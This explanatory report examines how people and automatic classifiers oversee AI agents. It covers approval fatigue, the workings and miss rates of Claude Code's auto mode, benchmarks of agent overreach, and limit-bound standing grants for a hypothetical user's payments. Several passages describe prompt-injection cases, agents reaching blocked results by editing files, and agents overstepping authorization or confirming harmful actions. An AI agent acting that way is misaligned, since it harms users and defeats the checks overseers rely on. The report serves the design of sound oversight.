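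Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The usual name for this decline in attention as prompts repeat is approval fatigue. Auto mode's block rate stayed level throughout the sessions.

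The testers and the automatic reviewer caught few of each other's mistakes. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and they were paid to get through a session, which gave them a reason to keep clicking. They were also judging coding commands, which are harder to read than a request like "Send $640 to the glass supplier". Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that did better in it. The study doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. This matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It also doesn't specify whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point, so the testers who saw it late may have differed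 in other ways from those who saw it early.

The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how Joan would do with her own money. It is easier to believe that people approve too readily, because research on older kinds of prompts also suggests this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarizes this research as showing that few people read or understand the permission screens shown when they install an app, and that they tend to accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. How well a warning works depends heavily on its design.

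The paper adds that agents pose a difficulty of their own, because an action may not include the fact needed to judge it. Even a careful reader can't spot a problem if the fact that reveals it, such as the glass supplier's corrected invoice, isn't on the screen.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80, the actions ran on automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Incident reports can't show how often approval works, but these suggest that bad prompts eventually lead people to stop reading any prompts.

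Joan may not notice when she starts paying less attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, found that participants could describe paying less attention but often didn't recognize it at the time. Sending Joan fewer prompts would therefore help more than telling her to be careful.

### Plans and single requests

Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's single permission requests and 39% of its plans. Most of the single requests are probably for safe, routine commands that even a perfectly attentive user would approve, so the 3% rate doesn't by itself show that people are failing to stop bad actions.

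The gap between the two figures doesn't necessarily support making fewer, larger proposals, because many of the rejections may be ordinary revisions. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan before it edits anything. The user can approve the plan or choose "No, keep planning" and say what to change.

A plan also contains more to disagree with. If a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, they would object to at least one step in 39% of 16-step plans, even if they read each step no more carefully than a single prompt. Real steps aren't independent and plans vary in length, but the example shows that the rejection rates alone are weak evidence of attention. Measuring attention would require hiding the same dangerous step in single prompts and in plans of various lengths, then comparing how often people caught it, and Anthropic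 reports no such test.

Approval fatigue is a better reason to combine prompts. If Joan's agent asks her to separately approve opening a payment page, filling in the amount, choosing the account and pressing the button, ten invoices produce 40 prompts, compared with ten if it makes one proposal per invoice. But if it put all ten invoices into one proposal, she could easily miss the one with a new account number. A reasonable proposal covers whatever Joan might want to accept or refuse on its own, so it would include all the steps of one payment but not payments to different suppliers.

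A plan is also too vague to replace the exact record described earlier. Joan might approve a plan that includes "clear out old job folders" and then find that the agent counted last spring's folders as old. She can approve the plan as a description of the work, but before deleting any folders, the agent still needs to submit a proposal that names them.

### Watching the agent work

Supervised execution often means watching the agent instead of reading prompts, which takes a different skill. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested this on websites with dark patterns, designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Human oversight helped participants avoid more dark patterns, but the work took more mental effort. Their attention also narrowed to the path the agent had chosen, and they became less aware of the dark patterns. They mostly reacted to visible trouble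 or passively accepted what the agent did.

People fell for the tricks because they followed habits and rules of thumb, while agents fell for them because they concentrated on finishing the task. Some agents noted an unwanted item in their reasoning logs but left it in place because removing it wasn't part of the task.

If Joan watches her agent order picture glass, she is likely to follow the cursor and may well miss a ticked box for delivery insurance. Pausing the agent just before it places the order is more useful than continuous watching, if ordinary software then shows her the payee, the total and every item on the order.

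### How auto mode reviews an action

Automatic review is the main alternative to asking the user. Anthropic introduced auto mode in Claude Code in March 2026, at first only on Team plans and with an administrator's approval (Help Net Security, *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, 2026). In August it became the default for individual and Team subscribers.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design. Fixed rules first check each tool call the agent requests. They let tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without review. They also allow edits to files inside the project, because programmers can normally restore earlier versions. Nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, goes to the classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block the call.

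The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue that the user "implicitly approved" something. It also removes what the tools returned, so hidden instructions in a web page don't reach the classifier. A separate check scans those results for prompt injection and adds a warning to the agent's context if it finds something suspicious.

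The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the call, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer is final. Most calls pass the quick check and don't need the second review.

Without the tool results, the classifier can miss a payment to the wrong account. If a fraudulent invoice led Joan's agent to request such a payment, the classifier would receive the requested account number but not the saved one. Joan's queue software therefore still needs to compare the two numbers for bank payments.

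When Claude Code blocks a call, the session continues, and the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it has no way to ask, it ends the run.

Anthropic divides the classifier's blocking rules into soft and hard denials. The user can override a soft denial by asking for the exact action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. Nothing the user says in the session can override a hard denial. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

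### Error rates from March to September

In March, Anthropic tested the whole system on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees' agents, and the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

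The quick first stage by itself would have missed 6.6% of those 52 cases, but it would also have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. A programmer whose agent makes hundreds of calls would be interrupted too often to work. Joan's agent might make 20 calls a day that need review, so at the same rate, using the first stage alone would interrupt her once or twice a day. It could therefore be reasonable for a personal agent to have a higher rate of false alarms than a coding agent.

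By August, Anthropic had two more measurements. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions in a two-week pilot, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks new to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The 7% isn't comparable with the 17% error rate from March, because the March cases came from well-meaning agents with doubtful permission and Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious.

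Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested. It found such harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Since users choose their own mode, those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

The prompt injection test mentioned earlier is weak evidence that the classifier stops attacks, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all of them on their own. None of the 720 attempts against auto mode succeeded, but with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded.

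Outside researchers have found worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the early version of auto mode in April on server and software maintenance. Each request had a clear goal but didn't specify which things the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. One reason was that 37% of all changes were edits to project files, which the classifier never reviews. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file. The classifier also missed 70% of the unauthorized actions it did review and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

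*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a personal agent's work, with 97 tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office software. In one, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, which requires changing one standing order from 1,100 to 1,200. The notice also contains an injected instruction to use the same tool to redirect another standing order, for a music subscription, to the attacker.

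Most tests of a permission system measure whether attacks succeed, so an attack counts as stopped even when the agent simply ignored the injection. Sharma and colleagues instead presented each system with thousands of tool calls that the tasks didn't need and recorded which it would have allowed. They weighted the calls by harm, so an unneeded payment counted 27 times as much as an unneeded look at a calendar.

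Auto mode would have allowed 30% of the unneeded calls by this measure. Four research systems using the same model to make decisions would have allowed between 8% and 11%, and a list of permitted tool names, with no limits on their arguments, would have allowed 36%. But auto mode also refused fewer legitimate calls, at most 2.5% of a sample, compared with 5% to 32% for the other four. It reduced the share of tasks completed by only 3.4 percentage points, while one of the stricter systems reduced it by 35.

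The comparison is a little unfair to auto mode, which is meant to block dangerous actions, not every unnecessary one. The researchers also had to prompt Claude Code to propose each call, and could score only the calls it then made. But auto mode would have allowed dangerous actions too: it would have let through the decisive calls in 74 of 581 attacks (13%), compared with 3% to 8% for the others.

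| Test of auto mode | Bad or unneeded actions allowed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, March: real cases of going too far | 17% | 0.4% of ordinary calls |
| Anthropic, March: artificial data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4% of ordinary calls |
| Ji and colleagues, April: unclear requests | 81% | 32% of those reviewed |
| Anthropic, August: commands from the tester study | 11% | Not reported |
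| Anthropic, August: artificial attacks, after fixes | 7% | Not reported |
| Sharma and colleagues, September: unneeded calls | 30%, weighted by harm | 1.3% to 2.5% |

The miss rates vary mainly with the kind of mistake. Auto mode is good at catching plainly dangerous actions but bad at judging whether a loosely worded request, such as Joan's "Deal with this invoice", covers an action.

This has mattered more since October 22, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The safety data it published in August cover only Claude Code, where mistakes are often easier to undo than a sent email. Of the tests in the table, only the one by Sharma and colleagues involves everyday accounts, and they ran it inside Claude Code.

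### What auto mode leaves to the user

Users still have to decide which actions they always want to see. Their own "ask" and "deny" rules apply before the classifier does, so Joan could let auto mode handle most things and still require a prompt for every payment. These rules match the text of a command, so they can miss the same action written differently. In Anthropic's example, a rule for `git push` misses `git -C <dir> push`. A rule that covers the whole payment tool is safer than one that matches particular words.

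Users also have to say which destinations they trust. By default, the classifier treats only the project folder and the online copies of the project already linked to it as trusted. A business would have to list its own storage and services in plain English, or auto mode may block routine work. Someone then has to review the blocked actions and decide which ones the agent may retry.

Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions. That suits a programmer who wants to leave a long job running, but it gives an agent that has misunderstood the task more time to do damage.

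The classifier also doesn't verify who is giving the instructions. When Sharma and colleagues requested a call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they tried. The design treats a clear instruction from the user as permission, which is sensible as long as the user wrote it. If a thief typed the same instruction into Joan's phone chat, the classifier would treat it as hers. Automatic review therefore can't replace the rule that limits what her phone may do.

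### Whether the agent knows when to ask

An agent that reliably stopped at the right moments would need much less review. In October 2026, Pochampally tested how reliably ten models do this, using 156 short scenarios that included 48 of the matched pairs described earlier. Each scenario contained an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model could act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse.

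Three computer science students labelled the scenarios for comparison, and they agreed with each other only moderately. The models acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would have held back. The models' decisions also hardly depended on whether other people would see the result, which the policy treats as a reason for supervision.

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and a way to ask the user questions. The tasks did not include a proposed action, so each model had to work out what to do. Every model asked less often than it had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had agreed with the students most often, had chosen to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgements but stopped to ask in only 4.2% of the tasks.

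The experiment doesn't show what caused the drop, because the tasks hid the proposed action, used a different response format and didn't mention permission, and any of these could be the cause. But the drop does mean that a model's answer to "Would you check with me before deleting this?" is poor evidence of what it will do.

The models did much better with explicit rules. Pochampally gave three of them written policies that settled each case, and they decided correctly 97% to 100% of the time, averaged across the cases where they should act and those where they should ask. All six mistakes were unnecessary questions. "Ask me before sending anything to a customer" is a much better instruction than "check with me if you're unsure". Joan can also put a rule this clear in her enforcement point, where compaction can't remove it. Instructions to the model are most useful for rules that ordinary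 software can't apply, such as asking before replying to a customer who sounds upset.

An agent can ask a sensible question and still fail to act on the user's answer. When a model asked a simple permission question and received "Yes, go ahead with that action," it made the call in 117 of 120 cases. When it asked about timing and received the same answer, it made the call only a third of the time, because the answer didn't specify a time. This is another reason agents should offer exact proposals.

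Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured what agents do when nothing stops them. They collected 44 documented cases of overreach and developed them into AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

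The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overreached in 19.2% of the runs, with rates for individual set-ups ranging from 10.5% to 26.6%. Overreach was about as common in runs where the agent completed the task, at 19.1%. More reasoning made no overall difference to how often agents overreached.

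In 87 pairs of matching tasks, agents overreached more often under everyday pressure (23.5% of the time) than when the task contained a malicious injection (17.6%). A defence that detects only attacks will miss much of this overreach.

Zhang and colleagues found overreach in every model and agent program they tested. Their claim that someone who delegates five tasks can expect overreach in one of them is too strong, because they built the tasks from known failures and put a temptation in each. Joan's agent probably meets fewer temptations when it files newsletters.

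Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Asking may have helped, or more careful agents may have asked more often. The user in these tests was another model, which answered only when contacted and was instructed to refuse anything outside the original request. A person answering their fiftieth prompt of the day would refuse less reliably, so asking would probably help less in practice.

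Agents can also take a harmful action after loading the page that shows why it is harmful. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer screen. In one set of runs with DeepSeek models, the page containing the fact that made an action harmful always loaded before the decision, but the agents still confirmed the action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared. When the fact was in an email they didn't need for the task, they hardly ever opened the email, so an agent that raises no concern may not have checked for one.

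### Choosing a reviewer for each action

Fixed rules should handle everything Joan can specify in advance, such as permanent deletions, new payees and changes to the agent's own permissions, because fatigue and persuasive messages don't affect them. Standing rules, which Yan tested with 113 people, can also cover routine cases without a prompt, as long as users write them more narrowly than many Claude Code users do.

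The agent is best placed to notice that a fact is missing. If there are two folders called "Henderson", it should ask which one Joan means. But the enforcement point should never treat an action as permitted just because the agent didn't ask about it.

An automatic reviewer is most useful for the many actions that no rule covers and nobody would read carefully, especially on the seven o'clock run when Joan is asleep. It can also check proposals before they reach her and remove the plainly bad ones, so she has fewer to read. It should be able to block an action or pass it on to her, but its approval alone shouldn't be enough for a high-impact action. A reviewer that blocks more readily than auto mode does would suit a personal agent, because a false alarm usually means only one more prompt for Joan.

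Joan should get the decisions that depend on something only she knows. In the tester study, people added almost nothing to automatic review, but they were looking at commands in someone else's project and had no special knowledge of it. Joan knows whether the supplier told her about a new bank account, or can ring and ask. She should get that payment as a separate proposal, not as the last of 40 prompts at the end of the day.

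## Delegating recurring low-risk tasks within limits

Joan is more likely to notice a new account number if she hasn't just answered dozens of routine prompts, so some tasks have to run without asking her. The policy allows this with a standing grant, which is permission for one recurring task with limits on tools, targets, amounts and time. Such a grant makes sense for archiving Joan's newsletters, for example, or for reordering her household groceries every week, which spends money.

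### What a review is worth

Asking Joan about every action prevents some losses, but it takes up her time. A review is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is a harmful error, d is the share of such errors that the reviewer catches, L is the average loss from an error, and c is the cost of one review. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose 2% of the emails the agent archives as newsletters are something else, and each mistake costs Joan 50 cents on average. She would catch half of these mistakes by checking every archived email, but each check takes 20 seconds, which she values at 8 cents. A check then saves her 0.02 × 0.50 × $0.50, or half a cent, on average and costs 16 times as much.

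Checking each email would make sense only if the average loss per wrongly archived email exceeded $8. A rare but expensive mistake could raise the average that much. If one wrongly archived email in 20 were an unpaid bill that ended up costing Joan $160, and the others cost nothing, the average would be $8. She can keep the average low by keeping all customer and supplier emails out of the task.

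A $900 payment might have a 1% chance of a harmful error. We can set d at 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, though Joan may well do better when her own money is at stake. A review then saves 0.01 × 0.136 × $900, or $1.22, on average. If she values her time as before, a review is worth doing when it takes less than about five minutes.

Even so, most of the risk remains, because the review only lowers the expected loss per payment from $9.00 to about $7.78 (0.01 × 0.864 × $900). Limits can remove more. If a rule that payments go only to saved account numbers stopped half of the errors, it would save $4.50 per payment, over three times as much as the review, and it would work equally well when Joan was tired.

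The formula leaves out how one review affects another. If newsletter prompts made Joan half as likely to notice a bad payment, the payment review would be worth 61 cents instead of $1.22, and that loss is part of the cost of the newsletter prompts. The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $900 as no worse than losing $9 for certain, though someone with $1,000 in the bank could reasonably consider the 1% chance worse.

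### Conditions for handing over a task

A low expected loss isn't enough to justify delegation, because Joan's estimates of p and L are guesses. Six conditions limit the damage if she guesses wrong.

The task should be stable, meaning that each run uses the same kind of input, follows the same steps and ends in a result Joan could describe beforehand. Ordinary software can then recognize a run that doesn't fit. "Reorder these 40 products from this grocer" is stable in this sense, but "Clear out old job folders" isn't, because which folders count as old depends on which customers might come back.

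The possible loss should be small and capped by something outside the model. A $90 limit in the agent's instructions could be lost during compaction, but a bank that limits the card to $90 a week will decline a larger order whatever the model's context contains. The total across repeated purchases also needs a cap, since $90 a week comes to $4,680 a year.

Joan should be able to undo a mistake, and have enough time to do it. She can move an archived email back to her inbox months later, but she can cancel a grocery order only until the shop starts packing it. Undoing can also be slow. According to Google, to reverse something Gemini Spark has done in Gmail or Calendar, the user follows a link in Spark's confirmation and makes the change by hand. That is fine for one calendar event but tedious for 300 emails.

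The agent should either read only trusted material or be able to affect only fixed targets. Microsoft advises designers to assume that a model's mistake or a prompt injection can trigger anything that a user's request can. Anyone can send Joan a newsletter, so she can't trust the input. The session that archives newsletters should therefore be able only to archive, not to send messages or open links. Microsoft favours software that labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted when the agent takes it in. A fixed rule could then apply the opening requirement to tasks that mix trusted and untrusted data.

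Someone has to read a log of what the agent did, because people can't undo a mistake they don't know about. The enforcement point should write the log, since an agent that mistakes a bill for a newsletter will also report it as a newsletter. The log should also be short, because Joan won't read 140 subject lines a week, but she might read a message that names the three senders whose mail the agent archived for the first time.

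Finally, the grant should expire. Joan may change grocers, go on holiday or forget that the grant exists. With an end date, the task stops even if she forgets it. For unattended purchases, AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol described earlier, recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. When a grant runs out, the renewal screen should show what the agent did with it, to help Joan decide whether to narrow it or let it lapse.

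### A grant for the weekly groceries

A grocery order spends money with an outside company, so it is a high-impact action and would normally need Joan's approval. The grant below makes an exception for this one task. The executor that makes her payments enforces most of its limits.

| Term | Joan's choice | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reorder household groceries that are running low | Agent's instructions |
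| Trigger | Every Wednesday at 7 am, from December 9, 2026 | Scheduler |
| May read | Her shopping list, her last four orders and the grocer's product pages | Separate session without access to her mail |
| May do | Fill a basket at one grocer and submit it | Tool list |
| Products | 40 that she has chosen, at most three of each | Executor |
| Delivery | Her home address | Executor |
| Each order | Up to $90, including delivery | Executor and bank card limit |
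| Frequency | One order a week, 12 in all | Executor |
| Total | $960 | Executor |
| Anything outside these terms | Becomes a proposal for Joan to approve | Executor |
| Undo | Joan can cancel until Thursday at 6 pm, for delivery on Friday | Grocer |
| Log | Itemized receipt sent to her phone on Wednesday, which she checks against the delivery | Executor |
| Pause | From any device, without a passkey | Executor |
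| Changes to the grant | Only at her desk, with a passkey | Executor |
| End | After 12 orders, or on February 28, 2027 | Executor |

The model's judgement matters only in the first row. If it misjudges what Joan needs, or text on a product page misleads it, the worst result in any week is $90 of groceries that she once chose but may not want. The product list is important because fixing the payee doesn't limit what the money buys. Many grocers sell gift cards, which a thief could spend as soon as the agent passed on the codes.

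AP2 offers a standard way to write the payment terms so that other companies can check them. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes an unattended mode in which the agent drafts the constraints, Joan approves them on a screen that no model controls, and the agent then shops without her. Joan should read the draft carefully before approving it, because an agent that had already picked up an injected instruction could propose loose terms.

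The approved terms include the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the matching private key. For each purchase, the agent signs the final basket and payment and presents them along with the terms Joan approved. The grocer checks the basket and the company that supplies the card details checks the payment. Both must use ordinary code for these checks.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines constraints on the payee, the payment method, the amount, the dates and how often the agent may pay. Three of Joan's limits might look like this:

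```json
[
  { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 9000 },
  { "type": "payment.agent_recurrence", "frequency": "WEEKLY", "max_occurrences": 12 },
  { "type": "payment.budget", "currency": "USD", "max": 960.00 }
]
```

The recurrence rule requires a minimum time between payments, so the agent can't place all 12 orders in one morning. To enforce the budget, the company checking the payment adds the new amount to what the agent has already spent under the grant and refuses the payment if the total exceeds $960.

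The 9000 in the first line is in cents. AP2 defines the field as a whole number of cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. Software that read Joan's figure as dollars would allow a $9,000 order. The budget would still cap spending at $960, which is a good reason to set two limits and have the bank set a third.

The list of products goes in a separate authorization, which the grocer checks. AP2 also produces signed receipts for use in disputes, but it leaves the dispute process to others. The receipts would help Joan if the grocer charged $140, but if the agent bought $85 of things she didn't need, they would show that she had authorized the purchase.

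### Errors between checks

Joan doesn't see each email before the agent archives it, so mistakes build up until she reads the log. If errors occur independently, the expected number between checks is the number of actions, n, multiplied by p. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 20 newsletters a day and the 2% error rate used above, the figures are:

| Time between checks | Emails archived | Expected errors | Expected loss | Chance of at least one error |
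|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One day | 20 | 0.4 | $0.20 | 33% |
| One week | 140 | 2.8 | $1.40 | 94% |
| 30 days | 600 | 12 | $6.00 | Over 99.9% |

Checking emails in batches can be worthwhile even when approving each one is not. Approving 140 emails one at a time would cost Joan $11.20 a week and save her 70 cents. Spending a minute on a weekly summary would cost her 24 cents and save the same 70 cents, if she still caught half of the errors. This assumes that a mistake costs nothing if she finds it within the week, which is true for most newsletters but not for a bill due tomorrow.

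Errors also tend to repeat. An agent that mistakes a moulding supplier's order confirmations for advertising will probably archive every one of them. If an error recurs on every run, the worst loss is the limit per run multiplied by the number of runs before anyone notices. With a $90 limit on her weekly grocery order, Joan could lose $90 if she checks every delivery, but $360 if she looks at the receipts every four weeks. Her losses therefore depend on how often she checks as well as on the spending limit.

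### What a clean record proves

After 12 good orders, Joan may want to raise the limit. She can use the rule of three to judge that record. If n independent runs produce no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

The rule follows from the chance of n runs without an error, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true error rate is p. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

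Twelve clean orders put an upper bound of 25% on the rate of bad orders, or 22% by the exact formula, so Joan's record is still consistent with a bad order every four or five weeks. A full year of clean weekly orders lowers the bound to about 6%. Getting to 1% takes 300 orders, which is nearly six years of weekly purchases but only 15 days of newsletters. A track record can therefore justify more freedom fairly soon for frequent, low-stakes actions, but a weekly purchase rarely provides enough evidence, so its safety has to come from the limits.

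Only runs that somebody checked count towards n. The count should restart when the vendor changes the model or the grocer redesigns its site, because the old runs came from a different process.

None of this works against an attacker, because the rule assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, and an attacker can create one that doesn't. After 300 harmless newsletters have caused no trouble, Joan knows only how the agent handles harmless newsletters. The next one could contain an injection that works every time. A patient attacker could even send ordinary issues for months until Joan loosened the grant. She should therefore base each limit on the worst the agent could do in a single run, however good its record.

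### When people write the rules themselves

Joan's grocery grant has 15 terms, and few people would write them. Yan's user study tested something much simpler. In it, 113 US adults who didn't work in software each supervised an agent through the same scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the tasks the user had set, and seven were overreach, such as buying the airport lounge pass.

Yan compared three designs. In the first, 34 people allowed or denied every action. In the second, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including every action that overreached, to the 44 people in that group. The remaining 35 people set four standing rules before the day began, choosing allow, ask or never for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

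The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 people chose it for all four categories. The rule-based design blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the design with automatic review, but that difference wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed most of the required actions.

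Careless "allow" rules caused only a small share of the overreach under the rule-based design. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, 15 ran automatically, and participants approved the other 133 when the agent asked. These participants approved 67% of the overreach they were shown, compared with 40% among people who reviewed everything.

Selection may explain the gap, but only part of it. The most cautious rule-writers may have chosen "never" and so seen no prompts, which left the more permissive people to answer them. But even if every action that didn't reach a prompt counts as a refusal, the rule-writers approved 133 of 245, or 54%. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but we can't tell from Yan's data why they approved more.

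Yan at first assigned people to the designs at random, but then recruited more people for the rule-based design alone to bring its numbers closer to the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. The gap between rules and per-action approval was 25.0 points among the 94 eligible participants from before that change, so the later recruits didn't create it, but only 16 of those 94 wrote rules. The study also used a simulated day with no real money or messages, and it can't isolate the effect of writing rules because the designs differed in several ways.

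The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. They didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting the rules, although Joan would set hers once and use them for weeks.

An "ask" rule delegates nothing, but it was an understandable choice for "spend money". That category covered both the airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass nobody had asked for, so "allow" was too loose and "never" too strict. The choice is harder to explain for private information, where 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything useful, though people couldn't have known that in advance.

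Yan suggests that software could help by drafting narrower rules. After a user approves several messages to one recipient, it could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about everyone else. This would produce grants more like Joan's without requiring her to write them from scratch. But the participants approved a lot of overreach, and a rule drafted from careless approvals would keep allowing it. The software should draft a rule only from approvals whose results the user has since seen and kept. Yan also proposes a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. This would work better when Joan is at her desk than for her seven o'clock run, when she may not be able to cancel in time.

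### How grants become too broad

Programmers do write allow rules, and many of these rules are nearly unlimited. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code users on the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly as much.

Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a nearly unlimited one; otherwise, about half did. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips all permission prompts.

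Some of these programmers may work in sandboxes where a broad rule does little harm, and Anthropic published the figures to argue for its own automatic reviewer. But a rule can easily widen. When a narrow rule doesn't cover a slightly different command, the user gets another prompt, and the quickest way to avoid more is to allow the whole program. Nothing later reminds the user to narrow the rule again.

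The same could happen to Joan's groceries. In the week of her daughter's birthday, a cake brings the order to $104, which is over her limit. If she raises the limit to $150, it will probably stay there. It is better for her to approve that one order as a proposal and leave the grant unchanged. This is why the agent proposes anything outside the grant's terms instead of returning an error message.

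People are also generous with personal data. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. For each piece of data that the assistant would pass to a tool, participants could choose to share it always, share it this once, withhold it this once or never share it. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't need. The researchers first asked participants about their privacy concerns, and every permission question warned that the assistant might collect too much.

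Despite the warnings, 95.1% of participants chose "always share" at least once. Only 3% never shared anything unnecessary, and nobody made the right choice every time. Participants were more careful with sensitive data and withheld their social security number in about 46% of cases where the task required it.

Most of the oversharing seems to have come from misjudging what the task needed. Participants shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and refused 62.5% of the time when they recognized that it didn't. A permission screen should therefore explain why the tool needs the data, and ideally the explanation should come from something other than the agent. These were hypothetical choices about data, though, and people might be stricter about spending.

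Wu and colleagues propose a different remedy, a model that learns from the past choices of a person and of similar people, then decides for that person. It predicted participants' decisions with 85.1% accuracy overall and 94.4% when it was confident. It could save Joan many prompts about harmless data. But it predicts what she would choose, and the study found that people often choose badly, so even a perfect predictor would overshare as often as Joan does. The model could reasonably suggest answers for low-sensitivity data, but the limits on a grant should come from what the task needs.

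### Delegation in Gemini Spark and Muse

Gemini Spark handles standing grants through schedules, which run a task at a set time or in response to an event. In Google's example, when a flight is delayed, Spark notifies the user and proposes a new itinerary. Having the agent respond automatically but only propose changes is a good pattern for anything Joan wouldn't hand over completely.

If Joan took literally Google's warning about schedules that run while the user is offline, she would lose most of the reason for having a schedule, since her agent starts work while she is asleep. A task is suitable only if no one needs to stop it, which means that she can accept any loss it causes and can still undo it when she wakes up.

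Google's inbox-decluttering example combines archiving newsletters with unsubscribing from mailing lists. Archiving meets the conditions above. Unsubscribing usually means opening a link or sending a message to an address that the sender chose, which a stranger could use to get data out or to confirm that someone reads the account. Joan could let Spark archive newsletters overnight and list the ones she might want to leave, so that she can unsubscribe herself.

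Scheduled tasks can also fail to run. Spark skips a scheduled run if 15 tasks are already in progress, and it pauses all schedules if the user's subscription lapses. Missing a newsletter run does no harm, but Joan would have no food for the weekend if her grocery order didn't go through. Her log should include missed runs as well as completed ones, and a program outside Spark has to report them.

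Android Authority's *Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you* (2026) reported in May that Google also planned to let Spark make purchases through AP2 in the following months, with users still approving high-stakes actions. How much Joan could delegate would then depend on whether Google counts an $85 grocery order as high-stakes.

Muse has finer permissions: according to Axios, users can limit each one to a particular task, service, transaction or period, and lower-risk tasks they have already authorized go ahead without another prompt. Meta's executives told Axios they were trying to avoid the reflexive approvals that come from asking about every small step. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) adds that each permission covers only what the user approved, and that Muse records every permission and lets the user change or withdraw it at any time.

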